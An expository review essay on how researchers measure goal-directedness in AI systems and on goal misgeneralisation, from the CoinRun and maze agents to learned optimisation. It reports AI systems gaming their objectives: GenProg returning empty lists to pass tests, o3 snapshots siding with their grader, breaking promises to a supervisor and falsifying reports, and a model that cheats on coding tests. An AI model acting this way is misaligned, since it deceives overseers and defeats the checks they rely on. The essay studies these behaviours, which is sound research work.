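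In their main example, a mouse stands on the middle one of three squares and tries to go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it intended with probability *p* = 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability *q* = 0.9 and otherwise on the left. If the mouse tries to go right, its chance of getting the cheese is

$$pq + (1-p)(1-q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70$$

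If it tries to go left, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.30. Suppose the experimenters put the cheese on the right only 10% of the time and give the mouse enough trials to learn this. The two chances swap, and a mouse that is trying to get the cheese will start going left. It should also switch if the experimenters place the cheese as often on each side as they did originally, but the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse goes the wrong way 75% of the time.

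The experimenters can also test whether the mouse cares about its position for its own sake by making its position irrelevant to whether it gets the cheese. If the mouse then stops adjusting to the ice, it cared about its position only as a means of getting cheese.

A thermostat fails this test. If someone replaces the heater with a cooler, the thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold, making the room colder. But its designers would have wired it differently if they had known about the cooler, so the thermostat and its designers together count as an agent.

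The same applies to most policies learned through reinforcement learning. If someone reverses the joystick in an Atari game that DQN has learned, the network will keep making the old moves and lose while its weights are frozen, but further training will teach it the new controls. Kenton and colleagues therefore regard the training process as an agent but not, in general, the policy it produces. They conclude that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them. Butlin also considers that process, but he concludes that the trained network has a goal.

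The Sokoban network would probably fail too, because the rule for moving boxes is built into its kernels. A minimax program would pass if someone gave it the new rules. A chat model might pass with its weights frozen, since a user could explain the new controls in the prompt.

A system can fail the test because it has no goal or because it does not understand what has changed. *Math for AI safety* (2026) notes that a system that kept succeeding after many such changes would need a world model to track which mechanism does what, as Richens and Everitt's theorem implies. A demanding version of the test therefore measures general competence as well as goal pursuit.

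Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure finds the right agents and goals, but only if the agents learn about every change and always respond optimally. The procedure can also miscount agents. For example, when a person and a robot share a goal, it treats all their decisions as those of a single agent.

### Scoring how well a goal predicts behaviour

The joystick test gives a yes-or-no answer. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) instead proposes a score called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. It measures how much better one can predict a system's behaviour by assuming it is pursuing a given goal than by guessing at random.

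A utility function expresses the goal by giving each outcome a number. The system may pursue the goal badly, so the researchers need a prediction for every level of success. At each level, they use the most random policy that achieves it, to avoid assuming anything more about the system. They then choose the prediction that fits best. With the notation slightly simplified, the score of a policy π for a utility function *U* is

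$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\pi^{m} \in \Pi_U}\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{D}\left(\log \pi^{m}(D \mid s_D) - \log \frac{1}{n_D}\right)\right]$$

Here Π<sub>*U*</sub> is the set of predictions, and π<sup>*m*</sup> is one of them. *D* is a decision the system makes, *s<sub>D</sub>* is the information it has when it decides, and *n<sub>D</sub>* is the number of options. The first logarithm measures how well the prediction does, and the second how well a random guess does.

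The running example is another mouse, which can see whether the cheese is to its left or right and moves towards it 80% of the time. The utility is +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. The most random policies all have the same form, in which the probability of moving towards the cheese is

$$\frac{e^{\beta}}{e^{\beta} + e^{-\beta}}$$

The number β expresses how strongly the mouse favours the cheese. Setting it to ln 2 gives a predicted probability of 2/(2 + 0.5), or 0.8, which matches the mouse's behaviour exactly. The average log probability of this prediction is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50. A random guess scores ln 0.5 = −0.69. The mouse's goal-directedness is the difference, 0.19.

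A mouse that always moved towards the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options, and a mouse that moved at random would score 0. A mouse that always ran away from the cheese would also score 0.69, because its aversion to cheese would predict its moves just as well. MacDermott and colleagues point out that anyone who dislikes this result could give such a mouse a negative score.

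They also calculated scores for a simulated agent that has to reach a target beside a cliff. When they enlarged the target from one square to four, the best policy's score fell, because more policies could now succeed and so success was weaker evidence of trying. They then searched by computer for the utility function that best predicted the policy. This score stayed high, because the policy always went to the nearest target squares, and a goal that included only those squares predicted it better than the reward they had actually used. A goal that fits a system's behaviour closely may therefore differ from the objective it was given, even when the system does exactly what its designers wanted.

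The score also depends heavily on which outcomes researchers measure. Any policy that always makes the same move in the same situation gets the maximum score for the goal of making exactly those moves. MacDermott and colleagues therefore think it would be uninformative to score a language model on the text it outputs. If researchers leave out the outcome that a system is pursuing, its score may be misleadingly low.

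The score is also limited to the conditions in which researchers observed the system. If every observed passenger wants to go to the station, the goals "take passengers where they want to go" and "drive to the station" predict a taxi program's behaviour equally well. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that deliberate changes like those of Kenton and colleagues could help separate real goals from ones that merely coincide with them.

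### What behaviour cannot reveal

An observer who knows a system's goal may still be unable to predict what it will do in new conditions. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) describes a hypothetical medical AI that chooses between treatments A and B. Its goal is to help as many patients as possible, and it has learned exactly how often each treatment works and how each relates to blood pressure. Doctors then want to use it for patients who also take a drug that improves their blood pressure.

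Two models of the disease fit everything the AI has seen. Under one, treatment A would help 20% of a new group of patients and treatment B would help 80%. Under the other, A would help 80% and B would help 40%. An observer cannot tell which model the AI has learned, and so cannot predict which treatment it will choose.

Bellot and colleagues prove exactly when an AI's past behaviour is enough to rule out a choice under new conditions. It is more likely to be enough when those conditions were already common in the AI's experience. The result assumes that the AI is competent and makes the best choice according to its own model, so an observer would know even less about a less capable system. Where past behaviour is not enough, better statistics on it would not help, and researchers would have to test the system in the new conditions or examine its internal model.

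### Does agency depend on a frame?

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that measuring agency requires first making several choices, which they call a reference frame. They start from a common definition in which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to pursue that goal. They argue that each of these four parts requires a choice.

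The **boundary** separates the system from its environment. A thermostat could be just the box on the wall or include the heater. When a person feels their way with a stick, the stick could count as part of the person or part of the environment. In a neural network, one could draw the boundary around all the layers, or around only the last few and treat the earlier ones as part of the environment.

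The **source of action** depends on which causes an observer includes. When a wrecking ball knocks down a wall, the wall moves, but the cause is outside the wall. On this point, Abel and colleagues cite Kenton and colleagues, whose procedure can find an agent when given one set of variables and no agent when given another.

Almost any behaviour fits some goal, so an observer has to choose which goal to attribute to a system. A broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20 degrees could have the goal of doing so, and a goal that values all outcomes equally is consistent with any behaviour. The observer therefore needs a further principle to decide which goals are meaningful.

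Whether a system adapts depends on which changes count. A frozen policy makes different moves in different situations. One observer could call this adapting, while another could say the policy never adapts because its rule is fixed.

Some of these arguments are stronger than others. The goal that values everything equally poses little problem for measurement, because it makes no predictions and the formula of MacDermott and colleagues gives it a score of zero. The broken thermostat fails the test of Kenton and colleagues because its output never changes. The choice of boundary is harder to avoid, and whether DQN passes that test depends on it.

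Whether a system has agency can be a meaningful question even if the answer depends on a frame. Speed also depends on a frame, since it is true both that a passenger asleep on a train is stationary relative to the seat and that the passenger is moving fast relative to the track. The comparison is imperfect because physicists can convert a speed from one frame to another, and nobody can yet do this for agency. Abel and colleagues acknowledge that they have no formal definition of a frame and no settled way of choosing one.

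In practice, the purpose of a question often settles the choices they call "arbitrary". A homeowner installing a cooler needs to know whether the thermostat on the wall will work with it, and it will not. The thermostat's manufacturer may want to know whether its engineers would adapt the design, and they would. The two answers do not conflict, because they are about different systems. Anyone who accepts a frame can also make objective comparisons within it. If the frame consists of the cheese and the two directions, a mouse that approaches the cheese 80% of the time scores higher than one that moves at random.

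Leaving the frame unstated can cause mistakes. In a common type of reinforcement learning, one part of the program, the critic, predicts the reward for each action, and another, the actor, uses those predictions to choose actions. Kenton and colleagues' procedure finds two agents here, one that seeks high ratings from the critic and one that seeks accurate predictions. When the same program is described with fewer variables, the procedure finds a single agent that seeks reward. Both descriptions are accurate, but someone who modelled only the critic as an agent could wrongly conclude that the program was not trying to influence its reward. Because the result depends on the frame, there is good reason to state the boundary, the variables and the changes tested, and to distrust a verdict that leaves them out.

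### The case against measuring goals

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that no measure of goal-directedness can be objective. In their view, a score measures only how well a formal model fits a system.

Some of their examples are weak because the mouse cannot affect the outcome. In one, the grid has no cheese, so every policy is equally good and wandering at random looks the same as searching for cheese. In another, a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. MEG gives a score of zero in such cases, but MacDermott and colleagues treat a low score as a lack of evidence for a goal, not as proof that there is none. An experimenter can test whether a mouse likes cheese by adding some to the grid.

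Their objection about detail is better. A mouse that runs to the cheese might want this piece or any piece, and might want to eat it now or keep it for later. The run would look the same in each case. Experimenters can separate two goals by offering the mouse a choice, but there are always finer distinctions to test. Researchers therefore can't reasonably expect a complete description of a system's goal, though they can rule out particular candidates.

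They also add a second mouse, so each mouse's best move depends on how the other decides. The calculation then grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. This seriously limits its practical use for AI systems that deal with people and with each other, but it does not show that the mice have no goals.

Rajcic and Søgaard are equally doubtful about finding goals inside a network. They criticise *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024), among other work. Xu and Rivera trained copies of the language model Llama 2 on maths problems, giving some copies feedback on every token and others on only one random token in each text. A classifier learned to identify which kind of feedback a model had received from its internal activity, and it still worked on models trained with a different set of problems. Xu and Rivera reason that sparse rewards favour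 systems that consider distant consequences. However, the classifier may be detecting only how often a model received feedback, rather than whether it has a goal.

To show that goals leave no common trace, Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two simple sorting tasks. They then trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned, but the classifier did no better than chance. This is weak evidence about goals, because sorting points into two groups hardly involves pursuing anything, and because the classifier used the networks' raw weights rather than their activity, which Xu and Rivera used. The result does show that networks can learn the same task with very different weights, so a method that works on one network may fail on another.

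Rajcic and Søgaard would prefer to watch how systems behave in realistic simulations without trying to define their goals. They accept that the existing measures can be useful if researchers state their assumptions.

### Combining behaviour with internal evidence

A system may fail at a task because it is not pursuing the goal or because it has misread its surroundings. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines both the moves and the internal activity of GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, to separate these explanations. The researchers gave the model a maze as text, with one token for each square, and told it to reach a goal square one step at a time.

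Researchers tested the model on 300 mazes, from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, and ran each maze ten times. The model made more mistakes on larger mazes and on those with more walls. Rotating or reflecting a maze, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, so the model was not just relying on a habit such as moving right.

In some mazes, a locked door blocked the way and the model had to fetch a key first. It succeeded every time. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. In another maze with two equally short routes, it took the route with a useless key 67% of the time. The researchers suspect the model had learned from its training data that keys usually help in games.

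They then trained probes to reconstruct the maze from the model's internal activity. The best probe identified up to 76% of squares correctly. It placed the model's own position and the goal within two squares of the right place on average, but it was poor at finding walls. Another probe predicted the next step 66% of the time using activity from just after the model had reasoned about its move. Using activity from before the reasoning, it was right 42% of the time, but it was better at predicting five or more steps in a row. Reasoning seems to shift the model's activity from the overall route to the immediate choice.

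One test compared the model's moves with the reconstructed mazes. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze would have been right in the reconstructed one. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many failures came from a faulty picture of the maze rather than a lack of goal pursuit. This is plausible, but an inaccurate map will make some wrong moves look right by chance. Across maze sizes, the model's moves also fitted the real maze slightly better than the reconstructed one, at about 87% compared with 82.5%. Allowing several possible positions for the model and the goal improved the fit, but it also made it easier for any move to count as correct.

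The causal evidence is even weaker. The researchers also used activation patching, replacing the model's activations with those from mazes where the goal or the model was in a different place. This changed the model's moves only when they patched every layer at once. Patching a single layer at the positions where the probes had decoded the maze had no effect, so it remains unclear whether the model uses that information to choose its moves.

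The study gives good evidence that a language model can pursue a goal through intermediate steps, but that goal came from the prompt. The closest thing to a competing goal was the model's attraction to the key in the maze without a door, where the key was useless. The model ignored that key in 83% of runs, so the attraction looks more like a bias than a goal of the model's own.

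## Ends that trained agents pursue when conditions change

A program can surprise its designers while pursuing exactly the objective they gave it. This happens often in evolutionary search, and *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 accounts from researchers in the field. In one, from 1994, Karl Sims wanted to evolve simulated creatures that could walk, and he scored each creature on its average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. Evolution produced tall, rigid creatures that gained speed by falling over, and some added a somersault to keep moving. To prevent this, Sims had to let each creature settle before scoring began.

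Another account concerns GenProg, which repairs faulty programs by evolving changes to them and scores each changed program by the number of tests it passes. Researchers tried it on a faulty sorting program, using tests that checked only whether the output was in order. GenProg made the program always return an empty list, which passed the tests because it had no items out of order.

Both results scored well on the measure the researchers had supplied, but that measure didn't capture what they wanted, and they could remove the trick by changing it. This is goal pursuit only in the weakest of the three senses, in which behaviour serves a supplied objective. Evidence of another goal would be an agent that remains skilful but scores badly because its skill now serves that goal instead.

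### Agents that run past the coin

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the game CoinRun. A character starts at the far left of a level and has to get past obstacles to reach a coin at the far right. Only collecting the coin earns a reward.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on 100,000 generated levels where the coin was always next to the wall at the right-hand end. In tests on levels with the coin in a random place, the agents still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end, but they generally ignored the coin.

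This is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent competently pursues the wrong end in new conditions although training rewarded the right one. "Get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward in every training level, so training did not favour the first over the second. When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin in just 2% of the training levels, agents pursued it far more reliably, and moving it in more levels increased their reliability further.

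In *CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023), a standard agent collected the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 levels with moved coins. A crude program that only moved right, sometimes jumping, did almost as well, collecting it in 55.50%, because many coins lie on the way. Armstrong and colleagues think the difference of 3.63 percentage points may come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, the agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall while the coin was visible behind the agent.

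Armstrong and colleagues were promoting their own proprietary training method, which reached 71.70%, so they had an interest in the standard agent doing poorly, but its poor result agrees with the earlier finding. Langosco and colleagues had used a fairer baseline, the rate at which an agent would hit the coin by accident if the coin were invisible. Their agents hit the coin more often than that, so the coin may still have attracted them somewhat.

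### A goal or a habit?

An agent that runs right might have the goal of reaching the end of the level, or it might only have a habit of moving right. Langosco and colleagues partly tested this. Their program had a critic, which predicts reward, and an actor, which chooses moves. The critic predicted the most reward when the character was next to the end wall, and the presence of a coin made no noticeable difference. When the researchers made the wall permeable, the actor ran straight through it all 114 times, although an actor trying to reach the wall should have stopped there or come back.

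This is evidence against the goal of reaching the wall, but the actor could still have either a goal of getting as far right as possible or just a habit of pressing right while avoiding obstacles. One could test which it is by building a level in which the path to the right is a dead end and the only route to the far side starts with a long walk left. An agent with the goal would turn back, while one with the habit would keep jumping against the dead end.

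Mirrored levels, with the start on the right and the usual end wall on the left, would also test whether an agent is trying to reach the end of the level or only moving right. An agent trying to reach the end would run left, while one only moving right would push against the wall on the right. Similar tests already exist for other games. *Rotation, Translation, and Cropping for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2020) describes training an agent on levels where a key and a door are always to its left, then testing it on levels where they are to its right.

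Failure on a mirrored level would be hard to interpret, however, because the whole picture would be unfamiliar. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) describe an agent that learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When they turned its view upside down, it got stuck and did nothing sensible. When they gave it a partner that always took the wrong order, it followed that partner skilfully, although it could observe the penalties it was collecting. Only the second result is goal misgeneralisation. The dead-end test has an advantage here because its level would look much like those in training.

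Langosco and colleagues also used Orseau and colleagues' method of comparing agents with devices. On a simple grid, the method assigned a 99.99% probability of being an agent to a program that always went to the goal's old location, and only 7% to one that had memorised a single route and wandered at random elsewhere. The researchers had scripted these paths themselves, so the result supports their definition but does not settle what the CoinRun agent learned. For now, CoinRun is only doubtful evidence that the agent has a goal of its own, the second of the three senses.

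### Mazes, keys and chests

A maze is a better test because an agent that only moved up and right would soon run into a wall. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a piece of cheese that was always in the top right corner. When they put the cheese elsewhere, the agent ignored it and found its way to the corner. They also trained agents with the cheese placed at random within an area around the corner. These agents still relied on location unless the area was quite large.

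In another task, the agent collects keys and uses them to open chests, and only opening a chest earns a reward. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless, but the agent still went out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in its on-screen inventory. Collecting keys had been a means of earning reward, and the agent kept collecting them when extra keys no longer helped it earn more.

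The agents' pursuit of the corner and the keys is fairly good evidence of a goal in the second sense. The agents reached these targets by different routes in different mazes, and neither target was the objective the designers had supplied.

Moving the coin in 2% of levels helped greatly in CoinRun, but this is not a general threshold. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, explain why a few corrective examples may fail. Suppose the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of training levels. An agent that always goes to the corner loses at most 1% of the available reward, so training can get within 1% of the best possible score without ever correcting it. In their simplified versions of the corner maze and the keys task, standard training went wrong until about 10% of levels distinguished the two goals. In a third task,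 with cheese on a dish, about 1% was enough.

They also tried choosing training levels by regret, which is how far the agent falls short of the best possible score:

$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta)$$

Here *V*(π; θ) is the expected reward of policy π in level θ. If the cheese is in the corner, an agent that heads for the corner has no regret. If the cheese is elsewhere, the same agent may earn 0 where 1 was possible, so its regret is 1 and the training program selects that level more often. When such levels made up 1% of the corner maze task, every regret-based method tested taught the agent to go to the cheese. In the keys task, one of these methods did worse than standard training because it could not reliably estimate the best possible score.

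So the end that an agent learns depends on which alternatives training rules out and on what the network learns most easily. Langosco and colleagues trained another maze agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then made it choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It went to the gem 89% of the time, following colour instead of shape.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found the opposite tendency in a larger experiment. They trained 108 agents to reach an object of a particular shape and colour, then trained most of them on a second object. Each agent afterwards chose between the objects in 276 different pairs. Shape generally affected their choices more than colour did, and features of the first object often stayed attractive after training on the second.

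The choices were also consistent. For each agent, Brown and Young gave every object a score *s* and predicted choices with the formula

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

An object whose score is 1 higher than another's should be chosen over it 73% of the time. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the more frequent choice in 89.73% of the rest. This shows that behaviour in new conditions can be orderly even when training did nothing to make it orderly. It is weaker evidence of goals, because a network that reacted more strongly to some shapes than to others would also choose consistently. Brown and Young also trained only one agent for each sequence of objects, so they could not measure how much chance affects the result.

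### Inside the maze network

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) tested one of Langosco and colleagues' networks, which had been trained with the cheese always in the top right five-by-five area of the maze. They used about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and to the top right corner separate. The network reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so it had not simply replaced the goal of reaching the cheese with that of reaching the corner.

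Three measures of distance predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether the agent would reach the cheese. Cheese that was close in a straight line attracted the agent more, even after the researchers accounted for the length of the walking route. Nearby cheese seems to activate a tendency to approach it, and the agent otherwise seems to head towards the top right.

About halfway through the network, 11 of its 128 channels track the position of the cheese. Mini and colleagues used activation patching to replace these channels with activity from other mazes. This changed the agent's preferred move at the fork between the routes in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, compared with 11% when it was in the same place. They could also redirect the agent by raising a single activation out of 32,768, after which it often headed for the corresponding part of the maze as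 if the cheese were there. This worked less well for places far from the route to the corner. Moving the actual cheese had a stronger effect, so other parts of the network probably track it too.

These channels are good evidence that the network represents a destination separately from the route, but that destination is the cheese, which training rewarded. The evidence about the corner, the unintended goal, is weaker. Mini and colleagues altered a copy of a maze so that the open path reached higher in the top right, and measured how the network's activity changed. Adding this change to the network's activity in the original maze made the agent more likely to go to the corner, but subtracting it didn't make the agent less likely to go there. The evidence that the corner is a goal of the network's own is therefore still mainly the agent's behaviour.

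These results also don't show that the network is an inner optimiser, with a search of its own, and Langosco and colleagues say so. Shah and colleagues count a system as having a goal if its behaviour fits one, even if no goal is represented inside the system. By their definition, the language model Gopher misgeneralised a goal after they gave it ten examples of sums with two unknown values, in which it had to ask the user for each value. Given 6 + 2, it asked, "What's 6?" Gopher could have had the goal of asking at least one question, but copying the pattern of the examples seems enough to explain its response.

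### Language models that side with their grader

In reinforcement learning, an automatic grader often scores a language model's answers. The model may learn to do what its developers want, or it may learn to work out what the grader rewards and do that. Both lead to the same behaviour as long as the grader rewards what the developers want, just as seeking the coin and seeking the end of the level did in CoinRun until the coin was moved. Setting up a similar conflict between the grader and the developers' wishes is a less reliable test, because a capable model may recognise that it is being tested.

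Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, instead changed what models believed. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as articles and memos, in which the grader prefers one style of code and users prefer another. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. The documents never described how a model behaves, so a copy could not learn to side with the grader by imitation. If each copy adopts the style it believes the grader prefers, the grader's preference influences the model more than the users' preference does.

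Højmark and colleagues first tried this on models they had trained to please a known party, and it usually identified that party. They then applied it to four snapshots of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that aimed at capability and included no safety training. The grader's influence, averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, tended to grow during the run relative to that of users and of OpenAI's leadership. The balance between users and leadership changed much less. The growth in the grader's influence was clear on some tasks and uncertain on others.

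In a further experiment on honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, and then could complete its task only by breaking the promise. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Snapshot of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
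|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

The gap is about 0.7 for the early snapshot and 4.2 for the late one on the log-odds scale that Højmark and colleagues use for the coding tasks. The late snapshot already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any documents, so the belief that the grader rewards finishing the task did not make it less honest. It became far more honest when it believed that the grader rewards honesty, even though the same documents described leadership as wanting the task finished. The pattern was similar in a second test, in which the model could falsify a report.

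This is good evidence that beliefs about the grader affected what the late snapshot did, and this influence was sometimes explicit in its written reasoning. It is weaker evidence about reinforcement learning in general, because it comes from one training run and mostly from short tasks. Training on the documents may also have changed the models in unintended ways. One independent result is similar, though. It involved a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had trained and that had learned to cheat on coding tests. On one coding-style choice, this version shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original.

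Siding with the grader is harder to classify than heading for the corner of a maze. The grader's score was the supplied objective, so a model that pursues it is doing what training rewarded, even when its developers wanted something else. Like GenProg's empty list, this behaviour clearly counts only in the first sense. It would also count in the second sense if the model sought the grader's approval to protect some further end, such as avoiding changes to itself. Højmark and colleagues deliberately define reward-seeking to cover both cases, and their experiment cannot distinguish between them. The experiment gives no evidence of self-direction, the third sense, because the researchers changed the model's behaviour by changing its beliefs about the grader, and the model did not set itself a new goal.

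## Whether training tends to produce systems that search for ends of their own

The agents that ran past the coin and the models that sided with their grader are individual cases, found by researchers who were looking for such behaviour. They do not establish whether training generally tends to produce systems with ends of their own. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives the best-known argument that it might.

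"Risks from Learned Optimization" counts a system as an optimiser only if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimiser, because its designer did the searching. Gradient descent is an optimiser, and the network it trains may be one too. If so, the inner optimiser is the network itself, not a separate agent inside it.

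Hubinger and colleagues hypothesise that training on varied tasks will tend to produce networks that search for good responses. They argue that when a system meets many different situations, searching for a response to each may work better than relying on responses fixed during training. Training also favours compact solutions, and search is compact because a short program can produce a huge number of different responses. But networks are selected only by their outputs, so the search may have a different objective from the one supplied in training. The hypothesis is mainly about systems more advanced than those of 2019.

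### Do varied tasks favour search?

Hubinger and colleagues measure optimisation in bits, where each bit halves the number of remaining candidates, so narrowing 1,024 possible policies to one takes ten bits. Training can do this narrowing in advance by tuning the network's responses, or the trained network can do it by searching when a situation comes up.

In their simplified model, an environment contains *N* kinds of situation, and each needs a completely different policy. Training can apply *P* bits in total. It costs *f*(*x*) of these to build a network that can apply *x* bits of search, and training divides the rest equally among the situations. The total for each situation is

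$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

and the model assumes that training will settle on the *x* that makes this largest.

Suppose training can apply 1,000 bits, and each bit of search takes 50 bits to build. Training could use all 1,000 bits on tuning, or use them to build a network that applies 20 bits of search. Training has to divide its tuning among the kinds of situation the network will meet, but the network can apply all 20 bits of search in each one. Tuning therefore provides more than search when there are 10 kinds of situation (100 bits for each) and less when there are 100 (10 bits for each). The two are equal at 50 kinds.

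A network may instead hold many heuristics, each useful in a wide range of situations. This can't happen in the model, where every situation needs a completely different policy. Suppose instead that a tenth of the tuning helps in all 100 kinds of situation. Each then gets 100 bits from the shared tuning and 9 from the rest, far more than the 20 from search. Real tasks usually share structure. Leela's network, for instance, combines look-ahead with general tendencies such as its preference for safe play. The model shows how variety could favour search, but only if the situations differ in ways that shared heuristics can't handle.

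Hubinger and colleagues also suggest that tasks involving people may favour search. People plan, so a system that predicts them may need some way to reason about planning, and could reuse it to plan for itself. This might apply to language models, which learn from human writing. But a model could also predict many plans from their typical wording. The evidence from rhymes and articles also suggests that smaller models learn to plan separately for each task.

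### Searching without trying every plan

People rarely plan by generating complete plans and throwing out the bad ones, a method called "babble and prune". In *What's General-Purpose Search*, johnswentworth (2022) argues that those who think search is too slow for training to favour it are often picturing this method.

A trip to the shops with 20 possible times, 12 shops and 5 routes has 1,200 possible plans. Someone with a full diary would first find a free time, then choose a shop near where they will be, and then pick a route, which takes at most 37 checks rather than 1,200. This works because the diary rules out the most options and the other choices are easy to fit around it. If the choices depended heavily on each other, the person might have to go back and change the time.

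johnswentworth uses "general-purpose search" to mean a process that can take any problem from a broad range and return a plan for solving it. Because the process isn't tied to one goal, it can also be used on parts of a problem. A program looking for a route from Los Angeles to Seattle can use the same search to find a route from Los Angeles to Sacramento. The General Problem Solver did something similar when it made clearing the smaller discs a subgoal. Trying complete plans one by one doesn't use such partial solutions.

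A search needs heuristics to be fast, and heuristics tend to be specialised. A program can get around this by generating heuristics through relaxation, which means ignoring some of a problem's constraints, solving the easier problem, and using the answer as a guide. In a maze, ignoring the walls makes the shortest path a straight line, so the program can first explore the squares with the shortest straight-line distance to the exit. This works for many other problems. Heuristics also tend to depend more on the surroundings than on the goal. For example, a busy person should look for a free time first whether planning a shopping trip or a holiday.

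In a comment on the essay, Leon Lang points out that some trial and error must remain, since even a program that lists open shops has to go through its database. johnswentworth agrees, but says that trying options one by one is fine once the problem is small, and that most of the work lies in breaking a large problem into small ones.

This is a good answer to the objection that search must be hopelessly slow, but it doesn't settle whether training will find such a procedure. The Sokoban network breaks its problem into pieces and works on them from both ends, but its search is specific to one rule for moving boxes, so it is far less general than the kind johnswentworth describes.

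### Compact programs can be slow

A maze also illustrates the claim that search is compact, because an algorithm that can solve any maze has a shorter description than a list of every turn in a long one. Hubinger and colleagues therefore suggest that a training method with a strong enough preference for short descriptions could produce a general maze solver even from training on a single maze.

Neural network training doesn't measure the length of programs, so this preference would have to arise indirectly. johnswentworth argues that it does, because a solution that depends on fewer weights leaves more of them free to vary. Suppose a network has ten weights, each with ten possible values. A solution that fixes three weights can occur in 10<sup>7</sup> ways, while one that fixes six can occur in 10<sup>4</sup>. If training were equally likely to reach any of these settings, it would find the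 first solution a thousand times as often.

Ivan Vendrov disputes this in the comments. Developers often use weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and a network with small weights need not correspond to a short program. Vendrov also argues that if most weights were free to vary, developers should be able to shrink a model like GPT-3 by a factor of 10 to 100, but in practice they managed a factor of about two before performance fell sharply. Lucius Bushnaq replies that even half the directions being free would be a large effect, and that the free directions may not line up with individual weights that developers could remove. Bushnaq also suspects that small weights and simple solutions are related, but had only preliminary mathematics to support this.

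Goldblum and colleagues' experiments support a general preference for simple patterns. But a short program can take a very long time to run, and a network with a fixed number of layers can do only a limited amount of computation in one forward pass. Hubinger and colleagues accept that pressure to compute quickly works against search, because it favours doing the computation during training and storing the results as heuristics.

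This objection is weaker for systems that can store intermediate results, such as the Sokoban network with its memory or a language model that writes out its reasoning. Hubinger and colleagues predicted that memory would favour inner search for this reason. They also predicted that search written by programmers would reduce the need for inner search. Leela's network learned some look-ahead despite the tree search outside it, but its training was unusual in rewarding it for matching that search's conclusions.

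Gradient descent could also fail to reach a search algorithm that would work well. It changes the weights in small steps, and most of these steps need to reduce the loss. A partly built search algorithm may not reduce the loss, in which case nothing would lead training to complete it.

### Can training find a search procedure?

Training can find simple optimisation procedures. For example, a prompt might pair the input 1 with the output 2 and the input 2 with the output 4, then ask for the output for 3. One way to answer is to multiply the input by a weight found by gradient descent. If the weight starts at 0, the slope of the total squared error is −2 × (1 × 2 + 2 × 4) = −20. One step with a learning rate of 0.1 raises the weight to 2, which gives the answer 6.

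The same answer comes from multiplying each example's input by the new input and by that example's output, adding the results and scaling the total: 0.2 × (1 × 3 × 2 + 2 × 3 × 4) = 6. Linear attention, a simplified form of attention, can compute exactly this sum. In 2022 Johannes von Oswald and colleagues showed that small transformers with linear attention learned to carry out such a gradient step within a forward pass when trained on many problems of this kind. This is optimisation only in a thin sense, because the task sets what the network has to fit to the examples in its prompt, and the procedure serves no aim beyond answering the question.

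A proof from November 2026 concerns something closer to planning. In *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, Ma and Sojoudi (2026) study transformers that look for a path through a graph, a set of points joined by one-way links. The transformers use depth-first search, which keeps moving to unvisited points and goes back a step at a dead end. If links lead from point 1 to points 2 and 3, and from 3 to 4, a search from 1 to 4 might visit 1, 2, 1, 3 and 4. The transformer outputs each point it visits, so its own output records where it has been.

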